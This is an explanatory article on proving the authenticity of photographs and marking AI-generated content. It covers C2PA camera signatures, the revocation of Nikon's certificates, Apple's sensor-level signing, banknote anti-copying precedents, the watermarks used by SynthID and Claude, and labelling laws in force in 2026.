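A miniature example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a picture has four pixels with brightness 12, 7, 10 and 20. Let the hash be the remainder when 1×12 + 2×7 + 3×10 + 4×20 = 136 is divided by 33, which is 4. In RSA, a common signature scheme, the private key could be the exponent 7 and the public key the exponent 3, both used with the number 33. The camera computes the signature and the viewer reverses the calculation:

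$$4^7 \bmod 33 = 16, \qquad 16^3 \bmod 33 = 4$$

The viewer gets 4, which matches the hash. If someone changes the second pixel from 7 to 8, the hash becomes 6, but the signature still gives 4, so the check fails.

This toy version is easy to break because anyone can factor 33 and work out the private key. Real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long. Real hash functions are also much stronger. A forger would need about 2²⁵⁶ (10⁷⁷) attempts to find a second file with the same SHA-256 hash.

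### Edits, lost signatures and photographed screens

Honest edits, including saving the picture with stronger compression, break the signature just as forgeries do. C2PA therefore lets editing software record its changes and sign a new manifest, which leaves a chain of records from the camera to the publisher. The viewer then has to trust the editor too. As *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains, a valid signature shows that the statements in a manifest have not changed since signing, but not that they are true.

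Uploading a picture to a website usually strips the manifest, and a screenshot never had one, so the picture then looks like any other unsigned picture. C2PA also allows a looser link between a picture and its record, such as a *perceptual hash*. This hash stays similar when the picture changes slightly, so it can reconnect a stripped copy with its record. But because the hash tolerates small changes, an attacker can design a different picture that matches the record.

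A photographed screen is harder to deal with. If someone displays an AI-generated picture and photographs it with a signing camera, the signature is valid, because the sensor really did receive that light. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* uses a 3D check that the subject was not a flat image on a screen. This check is itself a kind of classifier, and better displays might eventually defeat it, but its task is much narrower than that of a detector that must recognise the output of every generator.

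### Why better generators do not weaken a signature

A camera's signature would still work even if no classifier could recognise generated pictures, because it depends on possession of a key, not on how the picture looks. To put the signature on a fake, a forger has to find a file with the same hash as a signed picture, work out the private key or trick a camera into signing. Making the fake more realistic doesn't help with the first two, and helps with the third only if the camera inspects what it signs.

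AI could still help forgers in other ways, such as by finding flaws in a camera's software or in the mathematics of a signature scheme. Those would be advances in hacking and cryptanalysis, and would not necessarily come with each new image generator.

Signed photographs are also easier to protect than banknotes, which must resist copying because even a perfect duplicate is a counterfeit. A perfect duplicate of a signed photograph is as good as the original, and a million readers can each check their own copy. The signature only has to prevent people from altering the picture or moving the signature to another picture unnoticed. This requires only a secret key, whereas the optical-fibre scheme of 1993 needed a pattern that nobody could reproduce.

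The disadvantage is that a forger who gets hold of the key can sign any number of fakes, each with a valid signature, whereas the makers of supernotes had to print every note.

### The proposal to sign at the sensor

In the April position paper *On-Device Watermarking*, Kherraz (2025) argues that researchers should put less effort into marking AI pictures and more into marking real ones. Marking AI output requires nearly every generator provider to cooperate, and anyone can run a generator without the mark. Photographs, video and sound recordings all begin in a physical sensor, and relatively few companies make the hardware.

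Kherraz thinks C2PA alone does too little, because it leaves viewers to decide whether they trust the signer. C2PA helps with a picture from a known newspaper but not with one from a stranger. He proposes a signing chip placed just after the circuit that converts the sensor's electrical signal into numbers. Each chip would have its own key, and manufacturers would need a licence to use the design.

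His first precedent is the web, where a browser trusts a site because a certificate authority has vouched for it. A photo viewer could trust a camera in the same way. The parallel weakens over time, because a website can replace an expired certificate but a photographer cannot retake the picture, and a court may need to check the original photo years later.

The second precedent is Blu-ray. Companies need a licence to get the keys that unlock protected discs, and if someone extracts a player's key, the licensing body can stop that player from working with future discs. Kherraz takes this as proof that an industry can agree on secure hardware. But camera makers have a weaker reason to join than Blu-ray player makers did, because people can view an unsigned photograph on any screen, while an unlicensed player cannot play protected discs. He expects camera makers to join anyway, because AI will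 reduce demand for cameras and proof of authenticity would give people a reason to buy one.

He also addresses the objection that almost everyone edits pictures, suggesting that browsers show the signed original when a reader taps the edited version. To detect photographs of screens, he proposes recording depth data or training a model to recognise them.

Privacy is more difficult to protect. If each camera has one key, anyone can link all the pictures that camera has signed and perhaps identify the photographer. Cameras could share a key, but one stolen key would then discredit all of them. Kherraz prefers to give each chip a set of keys and have it choose one at random for each picture. The set would have to be large. With 100 keys and 50 published photographs, about 12 of the 1,225 pairs of photographs would share a key, which is enough to link many of the pictures. With 10,000 keys, the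 expected number of matching pairs falls to 0.12.

### Apple's version

Seventeen months after the position paper, Apple announced a Reference Image mode in which the iPhone 18 Pro's main sensor signs the raw pixels before the operating system receives them. Apple (2026) criticises products based on C2PA for signing only after the phone's software has processed the picture, since an attacker who controls the software can change it first.

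The phone stores the raw pixels as a "digital negative", which must be processed before it can be viewed. If the user wants a reference image, Apple's servers check the negative's signature, process it and sign the result. All reference images carry the same Apple signature, so outsiders cannot tell whether two came from the same phone. The system also obtains one timestamp before the picture is taken and another afterwards, which limits when it could have been taken.

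In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) calls the feature the most reliable approach to capture so far. Gregory has worked on such tools for over a decade at the human rights group WITNESS, and Apple briefed him before the launch. He notes that Apple also uses an AI model to check the raw data for pictures its sensors could not have produced, but has not said whether this check covers photographed screens. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised the same problem and objected that the promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud.

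### Nikon withdraws its certificates

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025. Photographers could apply for a certificate and load it onto the camera. Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack found that he could make the camera's multiple-exposure mode sign a picture from another source. He later got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane.

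Nikon acknowledged "an issue" and suspended its Authenticity Service in a public notice reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025). PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) quotes an email in which Nikon told users that it had confirmed a technical problem on 4 September and would invalidate every certificate issued so far. Nikon added that the credentials on existing pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance".

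Honest photographers therefore lost their proof along with the forger, as if a central bank had cancelled every note from one press because a counterfeiter had got into the building. Apple's design allows a more selective response, since the company can revoke single photographs as well as everything from one sensor, according to its announcement as quoted in *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026).

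Revocation also works only if someone checks for it. Nikon's manual warns that a camera kept offline will still show a revoked certificate as valid. The programs viewers use to check pictures did not look for revoked certificates by default, so they kept accepting Horshack's fakes.

In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) tested the picture months later. Adobe's tool still reported the signature as valid, another tool reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. C2PA makes the revocation check optional to protect privacy. It also forbids downloadable lists of revoked certificates, although the researchers say such lists would protect privacy better than the method it allows.

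### Weaknesses in the standard

Golaszewski and colleagues found other faults that don't require a stolen key. They replaced the trusted timestamp on a signed picture, and the checking software gave no warning. They were also able to change the location recorded by a Pixel 10 Pro phone, because the standard lets manufacturers leave parts of a file unprotected so that users can remove private details. A picture from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 but failed a year later, though the file had not changed. Expired certificates were one cause of such failures.

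The programme that certifies C2PA products relies largely on what companies report about themselves and does not examine their source code. The researchers advise against relying on the standard yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. Google's Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard incorporated some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

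Even a high security rating does not guarantee that a signed picture is genuine. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) published an AI-generated picture with a valid signature from Google's Pixel Camera app, which has the standard's highest rating. Buchanan argued in the August 2026 piece that the weakness could not realistically be patched.

These failures differ from a classifier's decay because no new generator caused them. Manufacturers can correct many of them with better software and stricter rules. Faulty hardware is harder to correct because the cameras, like old banknotes, are already in people's hands.

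### How widely cameras, phones and platforms use it

Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to support C2PA. Sony and Fujifilm followed in 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025). Professional use is also growing. In May, after technical work with Reuters, Canon (2026) introduced a system that lets news organisations check a picture's record from intake to publication. Stout's *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* reports that Sony began selling its verification service to individual photographers in December. The service covers still pictures but not video, although Sony's PXW-Z300, a professional video camera, does record credentials, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*.

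Phones matter more, because far more people carry them. Samsung's Galaxy S25, released in early 2025, added credentials only to pictures edited with AI, whereas the banknote method marks what is genuine. Later that year, Google's Pixel 10 phones began attaching credentials to every photograph taken with the Pixel Camera app, according to *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025). Apple's mode is off by default and works only with the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max.

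Viewing tools have improved too. Google Photos can show the message "Media captured with a camera" and the name of the company that signed the file. Since September 2026, Google Messages has shown similar details on Android for photographs, video and audio. However, it has nothing to show for files without credentials (Sood, 2026, *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*). Most uploads still remove credentials, so many pictures signed by a camera reach viewers unsigned.

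### Genuine recordings without a signature

A missing security feature is good evidence of forgery only if nearly all genuine items have the feature. If a share π of pictures is fake, a share *s* of genuine pictures reaches the viewer with a valid signature, and no fake has one, then

$$P(\text{fake} \mid \text{unsigned}) = \frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)(1-s)}$$

The table assumes that 10 per cent of pictures are fake.

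| Genuine pictures that arrive signed | Chance that an unsigned picture is fake |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 99% | 92% |

Even if half of all genuine pictures were signed, a missing signature would be weak evidence that a picture was fake. If 90 per cent were signed, viewers who rejected every unsigned picture would still be wrong almost half the time. Signatures become useful much sooner for confirming that a particular picture is genuine, because that does not depend on how many others are signed.

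The dollar had the same difficulty while many genuine notes still lacked a security thread, but banks gradually returned the old notes to the Federal Reserve, which destroyed them. No institution collects old photographs and replaces them with signed ones, and people have good reason to keep the old ones.

An archive can sign its old pictures now. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes such retroactive signing, in which the signer states what it believes about a picture's origin. With a secure timestamp, the signature can prove that the file existed by a certain date, though not that a camera took the picture. A picture signed in 2026 could not have come from a generator released in 2030, so signing early protects an archive's collection from the suspicion that later generators made it.

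Cheap and older cameras will also keep producing unsigned pictures for years. If viewers come to expect a signature, they may dismiss real footage from a witness who could not afford a newer phone.

Some witnesses have a signing device but cannot safely use it. In *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026), the technology writer Mike Masnick retells a scenario from WITNESS about a documentary maker who films corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass the footage to reporters anonymously. Her C2PA software asked for her name, email and country when she installed it, and the footage's record could reveal who she is. She could remove the record, but then the reporters would lose the proof too. Banknotes avoid this conflict because the issuer's mark identifies the note, not the person who spends it. Apple's shared signature comes close to this.

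Text has no equivalent of a camera sensor. An author can sign an essay to show that it came from them and that nobody has changed it since, but they might still have copied every word from a chatbot. A keyboard that signed each keystroke wouldn't prevent this, because the author could retype the chatbot's output. This would be harder to detect than a photographed screen, since retyping leaves no trace of the screen. Kherraz accepts that his proposal cannot cover text and suggests that research on marking AI output should focus on text.

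## Can generators be made to mark their output, as copiers were made to refuse banknotes?

To prevent counterfeiting, many copiers refuse to copy a page that shows a certain printed pattern, some image software refuses to process a picture that contains a hidden watermark, and many colour laser printers add dots that identify the machine. The pattern and the watermark are part of the genuine note, whereas the printer adds its dots to everything it prints. The dots are therefore the closest precedent for the marking that governments now ask of AI companies.

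### Controls in copiers, printers and software

The printed pattern is the EURion constellation, a group of five small yellow, green or orange circles that repeats at different angles across a note. The computer scientist Markus Kuhn found it on a 10-euro note in early 2002, while experimenting with a Xerox copier that refused banknotes. He named it after Orion and the currency code EUR. It had been on some banknotes since about 1996, and a 1994 patent application suggests that the Japanese company Omron designed it. On the dollar, the circles are the zeros in small yellow numbers, which were introduced with the coloured notes of 2003. This pattern could make a copier refuse the note, while the added colour alone gave little protection.

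Image software uses a different signal, a digital watermark in the note's artwork made by the company Digimarc. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, whose Counterfeit Deterrence System recognises the watermark, dates the system to May 2000, when the governors of the G10 central banks authorised work on a way to stop people counterfeiting with personal computers. The central banks gave the code to the industry for free, and Adobe built it into Photoshop CS in October 2003, as Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004) reported. A Federal Reserve spokeswoman would not say how many companies used it, citing confidentiality agreements.

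Hardware and software makers adopted the system voluntarily. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group has since grown to 36 central banks and note printers, according to its *About CBCDG*. Currency News reports that Digimarc's contract runs to the end of 2029, so by then its watermark will have been in use for about 25 years.

Xerox and Canon developed the tracking dots in the mid-1980s, partly to calm fears that people would use colour copiers to forge money. The machine encodes its identity and the date and time in tiny yellow dots printed across every page. Other manufacturers adopted the dots, but the public did not learn of them until 2004. The dots can help investigators trace a forgery, but they do not prevent one.

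In 2006 the National Research Council judged that the blocks in printers, scanners and software "undoubtedly deter casual counterfeiting" but would not stop a determined hacker. It also warned that a badly designed block could interfere with a machine's normal operation. Inkjet fakes passed in the United States nearly doubled between 2003 and 2005, just after Photoshop gained its block. Older printers, programs and banknotes remained in use, so the increase does not show that the block failed.

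### A secret pattern in text

A digital watermark marks a generator's output roughly as the dots mark a printer's. Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In one simple scheme, the generator uses a secret key and the previous token to split its vocabulary into two random halves, then makes the tokens in one half slightly more likely. The split changes at every step, so the generator doesn't favour the same words throughout. Anyone with the key can recreate the splits and count the favoured tokens.

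A person who doesn't know the key will choose a favoured token about half the time. In 200 tokens that makes 100 on average, with a variance of 200 × ½ × ½ = 50. If a text contains 130 favoured tokens, its score is

$$z = \frac{130 - 100}{\sqrt{50}} = 4.24$$

Human writing would reach 130 by chance only about once in 75,000 texts, if the tokens are treated as independent. The operator can therefore calculate the false positive rate instead of estimating it from samples of human writing. An essay by a non-native speaker is no more likely to score highly than any other, as long as the writer did not use the generator.

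This scheme slightly changes how often the generator uses each word. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a method without that side effect. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes it as a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, and traces this family of methods to a 2022 proposal by Scott Aaronson. A language model normally uses a random number to choose between likely words, such as "overcast" and "grey" after "The weather today was cold and". With the watermark, the key and the preceding few words determine that number. Each word is still chosen as often as before, but someone with the key can check whether the choices match the numbers it produces.

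Suppose a text contains 20 places where two words were equally likely. Claude would choose the word set by the key every time, while a person would match the key in all 20 places by chance with a probability of 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. A real test is more complicated because words are rarely equally likely and people edit the text.

### Hidden patterns in pictures

A picture can carry a much stronger mark. Suppose a generator uses a secret key to assign +1 or −1 to each of a million pixels, then raises or lowers each pixel's brightness by one level out of 256 to match, a change nobody would notice. To read the mark, software multiplies each pixel's difference from the average brightness by its secret +1 or −1 and adds up the results. The mark contributes 1,000,000 to the total. If brightness varies with a standard deviation of 40, the picture itself contributes a random amount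 of about 40 × √1,000,000 = 40,000, so the mark stands out by 25 standard deviations.

Cropping or rotating the picture would misalign that simple pattern. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe how Google DeepMind trained two neural networks to produce a more durable one:

1. **Hide.** An encoder makes small changes to a finished picture.
2. **Damage.** The training program compresses, crops, rotates or otherwise alters both marked and unmarked pictures.
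3. **Read.** A decoder guesses which pictures carry the mark.
4. **Adjust.** Training changes both networks to reduce the decoder's errors, while limiting how different the marked picture may look from the original.

In symbols, training looks for the encoder *f* and decoder *g* that solve

$$\min_{f,g}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(g(\tau(f(x))), +1) + \ell(g(\tau(x)), -1)\right] \quad \text{subject to } d(x, f(x)) \le \epsilon$$

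Here *x* is a picture, τ a random alteration, ℓ the penalty for a wrong answer, and *d* the visible difference between two pictures, which must not exceed ε. A larger ε makes the mark harder to destroy but easier to see. The mark can also carry a short message, but this makes it less durable for the same ε.

Google had used the system on more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025. To check that the mark was invisible, the team compared marked and unmarked versions side by side. The goal was for people to pick out the marked one only about half the time, no better than guessing. Logos, pixel art and black-and-white pictures were among the hardest to mark without visible damage.

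### Why a mark need not fade

Unlike a classifier, a watermark would still work if a generator matched genuine content perfectly. Under a scheme like Claude's, a perfect language model's output would look exactly like human writing to anyone without the key. The total variation distance between the two would be 0, so no classifier could beat guessing, but for someone with the key the distance could still be close to 1.

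New generators need not make detection less accurate either. SynthID's encoder marks finished pictures, so Google can use the same mark for every model it releases. If someone learns to remove or forge the mark, Google can change it for future pictures, much as the Treasury can issue a new note.

Better models could still weaken a text watermark, because the mark needs places where more than one word would do. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence naming Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where only "Mathematica" can come next. Factual passages and computer code therefore carry less of the mark than other writing. A future model that was more certain of the best word would leave fewer places to hide it.

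### What weakens it

Length matters most for text. If 65 per cent of the tokens are favoured, as in the worked example, the expected score for *n* tokens is 0.3√*n*. The last column assumes editing has removed half the surplus of favoured tokens.

| Tokens | Expected score, unedited | Expected score, edited |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 200 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 800 | 8.5 | 4.2 |

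After that much editing, a text has to be four times as long to reach the same score. Each replaced token also changes the split for the next one, so fewer changes are needed than this might suggest. If someone replaces half the tokens at random, only about a quarter of the tokens in the edited text were chosen by the generator and also follow a token it chose.

An attacker may also try to remove the mark or forge it on genuine content. Forgery could be more damaging, since a false mark on a real photograph would give people a reason to dismiss it. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. One precaution is to limit how often anyone can query the detector, because an attacker with unlimited access could keep altering a picture until the mark disappeared. But these limits make the detector less useful to the public.

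Another practical problem is that each company holds its own detector. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, notes that fact-checkers have to upload a picture to one provider's system after another. Using many detectors also increases false alarms. If 20 detectors each wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of genuine pictures, and their errors are independent, about 2 per cent of those pictures will set off at least one detector.

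### Copier makers and open models

Few companies made colour copiers, so central banks could get a banknote block into most machines through a few agreements. The block was built into the copier, so the owner could not easily remove it. Image software was less secure because anyone could write a program without the block.

AI generators are more like the software. If a company runs its model on its own servers, it can mark everything users receive. If it publishes the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can run a copy and leave out the watermarking step. Developers can try to train a mark into the weights, but someone who has the weights can train the model further, which may remove the mark. A later agreement cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

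The effect depends on who uses the unmarked generators. Suppose 10 per cent of pictures are AI-generated and 90 per cent of those carry a detectable mark. The chance that an unmarked picture is AI-generated is then

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.10}{0.10 \times 0.10 + 0.90} \approx 1.1\%$$

The unmarked tenth would not be a random selection, because people who want to deceive have the most reason to choose a generator that adds no mark. Among pictures made to deceive, the unmarked share would be much higher than a tenth. The National Research Council saw the same limitation in copier blocks, but avoiding those took some skill, while avoiding a watermark may only require choosing a different program.

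### The law in late 2026

The copier controls spread mainly through voluntary agreements, but three large jurisdictions now require AI companies to mark at least some content.

| Jurisdiction | In force | Content covered | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Text, images, audio, video | Add a machine-readable mark that can be detected |
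| California | 2 August 2026 | Images, audio, video | Add a hidden disclosure and offer a free detection tool |
| China | 1 September 2025 | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes | Add a hidden label to the file's metadata and, in many cases, a visible one |

The European duty comes from Article 50 of the AI Act. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, gave older systems the extra four months, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. That period has ended.

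The article does not prescribe a technique. The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in June. The code is voluntary, but companies that follow it have a recognised way to demonstrate compliance. Its main terms for providers are:

- Images, audio and video normally need two marks, a signed record in the file's metadata and a hidden watermark.
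- Plain text has nowhere to store metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text is exempt. The duty applies to text longer than 200 tokens.
- Detection must generally be free, but companies may restrict text detectors to verified experts while the results remain less reliable.
- A new detector must still recognise content that the company marked earlier.
- By 2 February 2027, companies must make their detectors work together, for example through a shared service or a public signal in the content that shows which detector to use.

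Classifiers are optional under the code. Its drafters judged that detectors which don't rely on a mark were not yet mature enough to meet the law's quality requirements.

By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed the code, and 103 of them had signed the section for providers, according to the European Commission (2026). The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image models.

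Open models remain the main gap. The code's first draft suggested that they carry marks in their weights, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. The final code only encourages model developers to build marking in. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) calls this change significant and adds that it is unclear who would be liable if someone spread a deepfake online after stripping its mark.

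California's AI Transparency Act applies to providers with more than a million monthly users. From January 2027, an amendment also forbids websites that host generators for download from knowingly offering one that doesn't add a hidden disclosure to its output. The amendment covers the distribution of open models, but not people who alter a model after downloading it.

China also requires online platforms to look for labels and warn users about content that appears to be AI-generated. Providers may leave out the visible label at a user's request if the user accepts responsibility and the provider keeps a record for at least six months.

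### Claude's watermark and the dispute over editing

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would watermark their text, citing the European law. It applies the watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region. Models released since 2 August have carried it from launch, and the company has been adding it to older ones. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists models from Claude Opus 3 to Fable 5.2, although some older ones may not mark text reliably if a developer changes the settings that control how they choose words. Files such as images carry a signed record instead.

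Unlike a printer's tracking dots, the mark contains no information about the user. Only Anthropic's key can reveal it, and the detector is available in private preview to regulators, police, journalists, researchers, educational organisations and some businesses.

The case for the watermark is that it gives a clearer signal than a classifier, with little effect on users. Anthropic says it found no effect on content, creativity or readability in internal tests. Google DeepMind had earlier watermarked some of Gemini's live responses and found no significant difference in users' ratings. The mark does not depend on Claude's style, so the detector should not flag a person who writes like a chatbot.

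The main complaint is that the mark cannot distinguish AI authorship from AI editing. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that human writing might be flagged even if Claude had only proofread, formatted or translated it. Anthropic accepts that the mark shows only that Claude was probably involved, but says that light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's words for the mark to be detected.

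The word-counting test shows how both can be right. The table assumes a final text of 1,000 tokens, in which 65 per cent of the AI's tokens and half of the person's are favoured. Claude's method would give different numbers but follow the same pattern.

| What the AI did | Tokens it chose | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected a person's grammar | 50 | 0.5 |
| Reworded two-fifths of a person's text | 400 | 3.8 |
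| Wrote two-fifths of the text itself | 400 | 3.8 |
| Translated a person's whole text | 1,000 | 9.5 |
| Wrote the whole text from a short request | 1,000 | 9.5 |

Text that an AI has only proofread barely registers on a watermark detector, but text it has translated scores as highly as text it wrote from scratch. This matters most for people who write in a second language. Classifiers have often mislabelled their unaided English as AI writing, which a watermark detector should not do. But if they write an essay in their own language and ask Claude to translate it, the translation will carry the full mark, and a school that treated the mark as proof of cheating would still wrong them.

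Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude's text* (2026) explains that the AI Act's duty to tell readers about AI-generated text generally covers only published text on matters of public interest. The duty does not apply if a person has genuinely reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper article that meets both conditions can therefore carry Claude's mark and lawfully appear without a label.

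An AI company could distinguish writing from editing by comparing its output with what users typed, but it would have to store people's private drafts. The European code makes logging outputs optional and specifies that this creates no general commitment to log or keep prompts.
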